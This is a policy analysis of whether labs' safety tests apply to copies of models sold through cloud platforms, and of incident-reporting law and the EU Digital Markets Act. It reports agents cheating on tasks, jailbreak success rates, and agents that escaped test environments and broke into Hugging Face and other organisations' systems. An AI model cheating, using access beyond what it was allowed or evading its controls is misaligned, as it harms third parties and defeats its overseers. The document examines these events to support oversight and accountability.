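Microsoft argues that testing by AI companies is not enough. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for combining companies' own evaluations with assessments by qualified outsiders and government tests of the most serious risks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

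Outside testing helps customers only if the evaluators name the models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had reported results for five language models without naming them. Several newer evaluators name the models they test and also cover risks that Microsoft's ranking omits.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Public test sets such as HarmBench lack this protection. The tracker's chemical weapons test uses jailbreaks, in single messages and over longer conversations, and measures the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

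Both figures are small, but attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰, or about 25%, against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 69% against Gemini 4 Neon. These estimates are rough because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again. Still, the estimates show why a difference of four percentage points can matter a great deal.

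Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. HarmBench cannot detect this kind of autonomous misbehaviour. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Models with publicly downloadable weights, many of which platforms sell, did worst.

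Other evaluators combine several tests into one score. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades companies rather than models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and four other developers, but not Amazon or Microsoft, so customers cannot use it to compare the three platforms.

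Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. This corrects a basic flaw in rankings by attack success rate, such as Microsoft's, which a useless model could top by refusing every request. Like Microsoft's ranking, the index does not yet cover deception.

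Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with the index. That gives a platform some influence over what an outside evaluator treats as a risk, though Nvidia was also a partner and more than 20 other organisations supported the work. A bigger limitation for cloud customers is that Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the labs' own services. Its score for a Claude model therefore applies to the service Anthropic sells directly, which may have different safeguards from the one on Bedrock.

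## Whether a lab's safety tests apply to the copy a platform runs

A system card describes how a model behaved when the lab tested it with the safeguards in place at the time. A customer who reads the card and then buys the model from a cloud platform assumes that the platform's copy behaves the same way. It often does, but two services can sell a model under the same name and answer the same request differently.

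### What can differ between copies

The platform may be running an older version of the model or its safeguards. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated the classifier that screens biology requests to its Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the update reached the company's own apps and developer service first, with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry "to follow". In the meantime, a toxicologist might have had a question refused on one service and answered on another.

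Numerical precision can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. A model picks each word by scoring the alternatives. Suppose that, in reply to such a request, "Sorry" scores 7.02 and "Sure" scores 7.01. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, makes the model cheaper to run but might round both scores to 7.0, so that "Sorry" no longer scores higher. Different chips can cause smaller rounding differences of the same kind.

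Whoever runs the model can also add hidden instructions. For example, Microsoft built a safety prompt into the Azure version of Grok 4.1, so xAI's own tests apply to a slightly different product.

Models with publicly downloadable weights give the clearest evidence, because every host starts from the same file. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported Artificial Analysis's scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a maths test. Azure's copy scored 93.3%, Google's 83.3% and Amazon's 80.0%. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports that accuracies later rose, which suggests that the hosts' set-up was at fault. A set-up error that lowers a model's maths score by ten points could also change which requests it refuses, though the maths test did not measure this. Customers cannot judge such differences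 from price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular open models, while their speed varied far more.

The table shows who makes each choice for Claude, judging by who operates the service. The contracts may give the labs more say.

| What can differ | Claude on Bedrock | Claude on Foundry | Claude on Google Cloud |
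|---|---|---|---|
| Version, chips, precision and hidden instructions | AWS | Anthropic | Google or Anthropic, depending on the service |
| Safety classifiers | Anthropic sets the policy; AWS runs the service | Anthropic | Anthropic sets the policy; Google or Anthropic runs the service |
| Retrying a refused request on another model | Customer | Customer | Customer, or Anthropic if the customer switches this on |
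| Keeping and reviewing traffic | AWS | Anthropic | Shared with Anthropic at Fable 5's launch; current rule unclear |

For OpenAI's models on Foundry, Microsoft runs the service and so makes most of the choices that Anthropic makes for Claude.

### Faults that appeared after the tests

Copies of a model can also come to behave differently by accident. In August and September 2025, several bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had affected Opus 3 too.

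Anthropic traced a drop in Claude's quality to three separate faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that users saw the episode as a sign of how hard it is to run Claude on three hardware platforms.

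Anthropic's pre-launch tests could not have caught faults that began in August. Two customers could also have got different results from Sonnet 4 on the same day, depending on which servers handled their requests. The incident record lists only Anthropic's own services as affected, so Bedrock customers could not tell from it whether their copy had the same faults.

### When Claude Fable declines a request

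The classifiers in Anthropic's Fable models cover the development of frontier AI models as well as cybersecurity and biology. What happens after they block a request depends on where the customer is using Fable.

When a request is declined in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead unless the user has turned this off. Opus 4.8 answers declined cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers those on biology and AI development. The app tells the user when it switches models. Neither model answers attempts to extract the original model's private reasoning.

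When Fable declines a request from a developer's software, the software gets a refusal by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says developers can ask Anthropic to retry declined requests automatically, but only on Anthropic's own service and the version of Claude that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud. On Bedrock, Foundry and Google's own version, the customer's software has to handle the retry. The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool has a setting for automatic retries, but UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the setting has no effect on those three services.

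Automatically retrying declined requests on Opus can change a safety score even when every copy of Fable is identical. Suppose the classifiers decline 90 of 100 harmful requests, and Fable complies with 2 of the other 10. A Bedrock customer who has set up no retries measures an attack success rate of 2%. If Opus complies with 5 of the 90 declined requests, a customer with automatic retries measures 7%.

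The rate of retries can also vary between tests. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that the weaker model stepped in during 27.6% of 801 trials on coding tasks, compared with 20.9% in Anthropic's system card. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on biology research questions, concluded that Anthropic's unusually high refusal rates are best understood as a property of the service more than of the model's weights. A platform that installed the same weights without the same classifiers could therefore get very different results.

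### Filters and monitoring

OpenAI's models also come with different protections on different clouds. On Azure, Microsoft's content filter is on by default. On Bedrock, AWS says it keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days and checks it automatically afterwards. That may help AWS catch a repeat offender, but it does not stop the first harmful reply from reaching the insurer's customer. OpenAI's models may refuse the request anyway, but the insurer should not assume that Bedrock has a similar filter on by default. On Google Cloud, it was unclear in October who ran OpenAI's models, and therefore who would set the filters.

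Anthropic requires extra data retention and safety review for Fable 5.1 wherever it is sold, according to AWS (2026), but on AWS the reviewer has changed from Anthropic to AWS itself. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was one of the models whose Bedrock customers had to share their data with Anthropic, which kept it for 30 days and could have people read it. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software vendor's guide, reported that Google Cloud customers had to turn on similar sharing. AWS has since dropped the sharing. According to its current documentation, AWS keeps Fable traffic itself for up to 30 days, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it.

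Until 31 December 2026, large customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt from having AWS keep their data when they use Fable on Bedrock. Two Bedrock customers may therefore get identical replies while AWS monitors only one of them for misuse. If a system card counts monitoring among the model's safeguards, it describes the monitored customer's service more accurately, and comparing the replies would not reveal this difference.

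### Comparing the answers statistically

An outsider can check for differences that show up in the replies by sending the same prompts to both services and using a two-sample test to assess whether the answers could plausibly come from the same source. The tester needs many answers because a model's word choice is partly random. Customers cannot turn that randomness down for Fable 5 on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

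Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k(lab, lab) + average k(platform, platform) − 2 × average k(lab, platform)

Here *k* measures how similar two answers are. The first term compares pairs of answers from the lab, the second compares pairs from the platform, and the third compares an answer from the lab with one from the platform. If the two services behave identically, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the platform's answers are unlike the lab's, the third average falls and the MMD rises. Gao and colleagues' preferred *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token.

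Small samples rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, even when the two models are identical, so the tester needs to know how large an MMD chance alone would produce. One way to find out is to pool the answers, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the MMD. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of those from a thousand such splits, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, for example by reducing their precision. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected an alteration 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies. All offered versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, so the researchers had a trusted copy to compare them with. The test flagged 11 services, including three of the four on Amazon's Bedrock, but none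 of the four on Microsoft's Azure. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft was one of them. One of the two was Together AI, which passed every test. Liang had co-founded the company and declared the interest.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's copy of one Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are more than two years old and cover models the platforms have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about Bedrock or Azure today. But they show that a well-known platform can serve a noticeably different copy without telling customers.

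### An example with refusals

A tester interested in safety can use a simpler *k*, which is 1 if both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests at the lab and 88 of the same 100 on the platform. Treating those rates as exact and pooling the requests gives:

MMD = 0.96² + 0.88² − 2 × 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.0064

The attack success rate is 4% at the lab and 12% on the platform, so a customer relying on the lab's figure would expect only a third of the harmful replies that the platform's copy produces under attack.

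How easily luck could explain the gap depends on whether the two services failed on the same requests. If the platform's 12 failures include all 4 of the lab's, the services differ on 8 requests, and the platform did worse on all 8. Between equally safe services, a split that one-sided would happen about 0.8% of the time. If the failures don't overlap at all, the services differ on 16 requests, with the platform doing worse on 12 and the lab on 4. Equally safe services would show a split at least that uneven about 7.7% of the time. The tester should therefore keep the individual answers, and ideally send each request several times.

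Even a tester who finds a convincing gap won't know its cause. The platform might use an older classifier, run the model at lower precision or include a hidden instruction to be more helpful, or a weaker model might be answering some requests. The tester can narrow this down by switching off optional filters, matching the settings, and checking which model each reply names. But the lab's own service may also have changed since the lab wrote the system card, so the platform's copy could be the one that matches the card.

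### Why later tests often disagree

Research since 2024 has shown that these tests easily raise false alarms. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models' weights unchanged and altered only the instructions placed before each prompt. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly indicated a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and for three of the models a single blank space was enough to cause this error. Wang and colleagues' own test compares which tool a model picks when several would do the job, such as three calendar programs. It made this mistake only once and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

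A test that ignores hidden instructions has a serious drawback for a customer worried about safety, though, because those instructions can change what the model refuses. A copy that has lost its safety prompt would probably still pick the same calendar program. Wang and colleagues' other check is more useful here. They compared the number of tokens a service reported for a prompt with their own count, because extra tokens suggest the service added text.

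A platform might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sent a tenth of harmful requests to a model that complies half the time, a 4% attack success rate would rise to 8.6%. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested ways to detect such substitution while allowing for the many settings that honest hosts use. With 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% substitution. The company's own method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but never in one of the others.

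Reduced precision is hard to detect too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that successful detection depends on the model and the prompts. The method in *API-TAIL* also requires a copy of the model's weights, which outsiders can get for Llama but not for Claude or GPT. For Claude and GPT, the best available reference for comparison is the lab's own service.

### What to find out before relying on a system card

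Before the insurer relies on a system card for its chatbot, it needs to know whether the card covers the exact version on sale and whether the lab tested the bare model or the model with its classifiers. It should then ask whoever runs the service:

- whether the precision or the built-in instructions differ from those in the lab's tests;
- which classifiers and filters are on by default, and when each last changed;
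- what happens to a refused request, and which model answers it;
- whether anyone monitors the insurer's own traffic for misuse.

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the lab's own safety tests on the platform's copy. The lab already has the questions and the grading method, so it could publish both scores together, with the date of each. Until labs or platforms do this, the insurer can save a few hundred test requests of its own and run them before launch and again whenever the model or its safeguards change.

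## Who reports an incident, and to whom

The tests an insurer runs before launch cannot catch a flaw that someone discovers a month later. After launch, the insurer depends on the platform or the lab to warn it about such flaws, and the main AI laws don't require either of them to do so.

Before anyone can issue a warning, someone has to notice the problem, identify the model involved and tell the people who can fix it. The company that notices the problem is often not the one legally required to report it.

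### Who sees the problem first

Whoever runs the service, whether the platform or the lab, is best placed to notice when a customer misuses a model, for example to write thousands of scam messages. If the culprit is using the insurer's own chatbot, the insurer might notice first, but only if someone reads the logs.

Customers tend to learn of a model's harmful behaviour in ordinary use before the cloud platform or the lab does. Suppose an insurer's chatbot, which runs an Anthropic model on AWS, tells a man with a head injury that he doesn't need a doctor. A misuse classifier probably wouldn't flag the conversation, and neither AWS nor Anthropic would know that the man later collapsed. The insurer would hear about it from his family, and Anthropic would hear only if the insurer passed the complaint on.

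In a security breach, the company whose systems the intruder entered will probably notice it first. If someone steals the insurer's cloud password, either the insurer or the platform could be first to notice. If someone steals a model's weights, it could be the platform, which may hold a copy to run the service. The lab might then learn from a competitor that its most valuable property had been stolen.

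Platforms and customers can see almost nothing of what happens inside a lab during testing. The lab's own staff should notice an accident there, but if the model reaches systems outside the lab, the victim may notice sooner.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its voluntary code of practice, which labs can sign to help show they comply, adds reporting deadlines. In the United States, California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

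The California row below follows the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack. The New York row follows the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
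| EU code of practice | Labs that signed its safety chapter | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
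| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

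None of these rules requires a platform to report an incident merely because it hosts another lab's model. California and New York put the duty on whoever trained the model or began training it. The AI Act puts it on the provider, which broadly means the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Amazon would have to report a qualifying incident involving a large enough model of its own, but not one involving Claude on Bedrock. New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

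A platform can still report an incident voluntarily. California accepts confidential reports from members of the public through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and New York has to set up a similar channel. Neither state's reporting rules would require a platform that reported a rival's model to hold its own models to the same standard.

These incident-reporting rules also don't require anyone to tell customers. Reports to both states are exempt from public-records laws. Officials may share them with other parts of government, and each state will publish an annual summary, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Incident information in those summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, so the insurer could learn that incidents had occurred but not that its own model was involved in one.

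The definition of a critical safety incident is very narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by Arnold and Llerena (2026), points out that California, New York and Illinois all use the same one, and that three of its four categories require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
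- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. If a thief copied a frontier model from a platform's servers, California would therefore not require a report until somebody was hurt, whereas the EU's code would require a signatory to report the theft within five days.

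### The agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both labs were measuring the models' hacking skills and had switched off safeguards that protect the versions on sale.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after an outage, but the people leading the response didn't understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen. Agents then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the intrusion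 the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI told the victim a day after it understood what had happened, but about eight weeks after the first signs. Most of the delay occurred because information stayed with one team. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

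Anthropic looked for similar cases after reading OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents affecting three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything or might ever have found out without the review.

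OpenAI's case did not trigger California's SB 53. An official from Cal OES told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which reports that the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents or similar ones at Meta either. Arnold and Llerena had expected it to be uncertain whether OpenAI's case would qualify. They thought only the deception category could apply, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available. It was harder still to argue that the break-in demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They object that a lab may need an investigation to answer such questions, even though the report is supposed to start that investigation.

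That objection is persuasive, and OpenAI itself now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also urges California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Voluntary disclosure has limits even when a lab is fairly open. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that the inquiry covered only 18 days, starting on 26 June, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

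The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had hit any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

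The labs may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers were disputing the Act's scope in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The exemption fits the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which Microsoft was selling on Foundry by 11 July.

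### Did the platforms tell their customers?

The platforms also offered some of the models involved. Besides GPT-5.6 Sol, these included Claude Opus 4.7, which Microsoft listed in Foundry, and Claude Mythos 5, which AWS made available to a small group on Bedrock.

In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) lists Hugging Face, the owners of other affected services, and the maker of a flawed piece of software among those it had told or would tell. Anthropic lists its testing partner, the affected organisations, and the operators of a software registry. Neither company mentions alerting a cloud platform or asking one to warn its customers. Amazon, Microsoft or Google may still have warned customers, since they could have emailed account holders without publishing anything. The 11 July version of Microsoft's catalogue page for GPT-5.6 Sol can't show whether Microsoft did, because OpenAI disclosed the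 incident ten days later.

There was a reasonable case for not sending an urgent notice. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked, and Anthropic ran its tests on systems with no access to customer data. Both labs also said the safeguards on their released products would have made a difference. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

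But a company that builds an agent on Foundry or Bedrock supplies its own instructions and much of its own software, so it can't assume it gets the same hundredfold reduction. If the insurer had given such an agent access to its claims system, it would have wanted to know which of ChatGPT's protections the agent lacked. The platform could have told the insurer that without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

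### What the platforms promise

The platforms' published policies deal mainly with two situations: a customer who breaks the rules, and a leak of a customer's data.

All three platforms monitor for abuse. If an account looks suspicious, they may contact the customer, who must explain or fix the problem or risk losing access. This helps when the customer or one of its users is the offender. But it does little for the insurer when the suspicious account belongs to someone else, even if the same technique would work on the insurer's chatbot.

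In their standard data-processing terms, the platforms promise to notify a customer without undue delay if a breach of the platform's security exposes that customer's data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires this for personal data. The notice has to come from the company that processes the data, which for Claude on Foundry is Anthropic. The promise does not cover a model that starts giving dangerous advice without leaking any data.

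AWS, Microsoft and Google also publish security bulletins. A typical bulletin describes a software flaw, the versions it affects and the update that fixes it. A new jailbreak doesn't fit this format well, because the customer has no update to install and the fix may be a change to a classifier that the customer never sees. The platforms could still use bulletins to report that a safeguard had failed and which services were affected.

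Promises to share reports with the lab are harder to find. AWS generally keeps Bedrock customers' data from the lab, but its abuse team can still describe a trick to the lab without including any customer's name or text. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement gives customers no right to hear about vulnerabilities.

### A flaw in a rival's model

Suppose that in February 2027 a platform sells its own model and a rival lab's, and runs both on its own machines. It has promised customers not to share their data with the lab. Its contract with the lab bars the platform from disclosing an unfixed flaw in the lab's model to outsiders unless the law requires it. The lab has signed the EU's code of practice.

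| Day | What happens | Notice required | Notice optional | Notice barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The abuse team finds 40 accounts using the same trick to get past the rival model's safeguards | None | Describing the trick to the lab | Giving the lab the customers' names or text |
| 2 | The trick also works on the platform's own model, whose developers hear at once and fix it overnight | None | Telling the own model's customers | None |
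| 4 | The platform tells the lab | None | None | Telling the rival model's customers |
| 7 | The platform learns that a criminal used the trick in an attack on a European hospital and that a patient died; it tells the lab the same day | The lab must tell the AI Office by day 17, or by day 9 if the disruption was serious and irreversible | The lab may also tell California and New York | Telling the rival model's customers |
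| 9 | The platform finds that the trick made the insurer's chatbot reveal claimants' medical records | The platform must tell the insurer, which normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority | None | Naming the insurer to other customers |
| 12 | The lab fixes the copy it runs itself | None | The lab may tell customers that the platform's copy is still exposed | The platform still may not tell them |
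| 15 | The platform installs the fix | None | Publishing an account of the flaw | Naming the affected customers |

The insurer is the only customer that anyone is required to notify. It learns of the flaw on day 9 because its chatbot gave out medical records, which data protection law covers. If the chatbot had instead given out instructions for making poison, the platform would not have had to tell the insurer.

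A single death is enough to require a report in Europe, but in California and New York a criminal's attack must be reported only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The 24-hour rule doesn't lower that threshold, because it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition.

The European deadlines depend on when the lab learns of its model's involvement. If the platform had waited until day 27 to tell the lab about the hospital attack, the lab could have reported the death on day 37 and still been on time. None of the reporting rules in the table of laws would have penalised the platform for the extra 20 days.

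The platform told its own developers on day 2 and the rival lab on day 4. A two-day gap could be innocent, since it is quicker to reach colleagues than to find the right contact at another company. Customers would have reason to suspect favouritism if the gap were two days in one case and three weeks in the next, or if the same developer was always warned first. The dates on which a platform warned each developer are therefore worth recording. The dates of the fixes are less informative, because the platform can't repair a model that belongs to someone else.

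### Waiting for a fix

Under the contract in this example, the platform must wait eleven days after telling the lab before it can warn the rival model's customers. There is a good argument for some delay, because a jailbreak is usually just text, and anyone who reads a full description can use it within minutes. Security researchers face the same problem with software and often give the maker time to fix a flaw before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days.

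A platform's delay is much easier to defend when it withholds the details of a flaw than when it withholds the flaw's existence. Suppose attackers extract 200 harmful replies a day through customers' chatbots, or 2,200 in the eleven days between day 4 and the fix. If the platform published the trick on day 4 and attacks rose tenfold, the total would be 22,000. The platform could instead warn customers that a safeguard had failed, without explaining how, and advise them to switch on an extra filter. If customers handling half the traffic did so, and the filter blocked 80% of the harmful replies, the total would fall to 1,320.

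Both labs released information in stages in 2026. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July and published its full technical report on 26 August, while Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which had not yet said when it would publish its report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar order for legally required reports when rapid reporting would interfere with a repair, with a simple notice first and a thorough account once the incident is over.

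A ninety-day disclosure deadline would be too long for most hosted models. A software maker must wait for thousands of customers to install an update, but a lab or platform can change a classifier for everyone on its service at once. For models with downloadable weights, a complete fix may never arrive because people keep their old copies. A rule against disclosing a flaw until it is fixed could therefore prevent disclosure permanently. A fixed deadline would avoid that, and would also stop a platform from waiting longer when the flawed model is its own.

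## What the law requires of a platform

In the hospital attack example, the insurer received a warning only because data protection law required one. None of the main EU, UK and US laws on AI, competition or product safety sets out a neutrality duty for safety information, but several cover part of what such a duty would require. One of the strictest, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), began to apply to two of the three platforms in December 2026.

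### Amazon and Microsoft become cloud gatekeepers

The DMA restricts how the largest digital companies treat the businesses that depend on them to reach customers. Once the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, the company has six months to comply. On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated Amazon for AWS and Microsoft for Azure, the first gatekeepers for cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover.

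The law normally presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure don't meet these thresholds, and individual users are hard to count because cloud companies sell mostly to other companies. The Commission therefore had to rely on other evidence. It found that AWS and Azure are the largest cloud services in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave.

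In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) also called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". If the Commission is right, a popular model such as Claude brings in customers who then stay for the storage and databases.

Amazon plans to appeal. It argues that the decision is wrong on the facts and the law, and will deter investment, slow access to AI and raise costs for European organisations (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). An appeal to the EU courts doesn't suspend a decision automatically, so Amazon has to prepare to comply anyway. Microsoft's main complaint is that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*).

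Before the final decision, *Clouded Judgment* (2026), from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, raised a more basic objection. It argues that a gateway connects two groups of users, whereas cloud computing is an input, like electricity. A business that hosts an app on AWS doesn't reach its customers "through" AWS in any way they would notice. The argument is good for storage but weak for Bedrock, where labs do reach customers through AWS. Cloud marketplaces supplied almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The EU's General Court has also held that a service can be a gateway without being the only channel to customers. However, the Commission's published reasons cover AWS and Azure as a whole and don't single out their model marketplaces.

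Google Cloud has about 14% of the world cloud market, against 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* welcomes the decision but calls for the Commission to investigate Google Cloud as well. Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* warns that leaving Google out could give it an unfair advantage. Google's market share understates the problem for AI models, because Google sells rivals' models alongside its own Gemini.

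A third investigation, into whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud services, is still open. ICLE expects the report in about May 2027, a month before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply. After such an investigation, the Commission can use secondary legislation to extend some of the DMA's obligations to more kinds of service.

No court has yet applied the DMA's rules on data, ranking and access to a model marketplace, so their effect on Bedrock and Foundry can only be inferred from the text.

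### Using a rival's data

Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using its business users' non-public data to compete with them. The ban also covers data from those users' customers and anything the gatekeeper can infer from their activity. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, applies the ban specifically to cloud services and to stores where cloud customers get software. Faisal reports that a Commission official described the obligation similarly, saying the companies cannot use information from services hosted on their clouds to compete with third parties.

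The Act defines a business user as anyone who uses the service commercially to provide goods or services to others. Anthropic probably qualifies when it offers Claude through Bedrock. If so, Amazon's Nova team could not use private data about which customers buy Claude, and what they buy it for, to win those customers over. FTC staff found at least one platform basing business decisions on comparisons of this kind, so the rule would address a documented practice. A lab is less likely to qualify when the platform sells the lab's model itself. For example, a lab that licenses a model to Microsoft for resale may count as Microsoft's supplier rather than as a user of Azure.

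Article 6(2) could also get in the way of safety. Suppose Bedrock's abuse team found a trick that defeats Claude's safeguards. Amazon clearly could not give the unpublished finding to its salespeople. A strict reading would also forbid Nova's developers from using it to fix Nova, because they would be improving a competing product. On a narrower reading, closing a security hole is not using data "in competition" with anyone. That reading makes more sense, and the Commission could confirm it in guidance. Until it does, a cautious lawyer at Amazon might block a warning that would protect Nova's customers.

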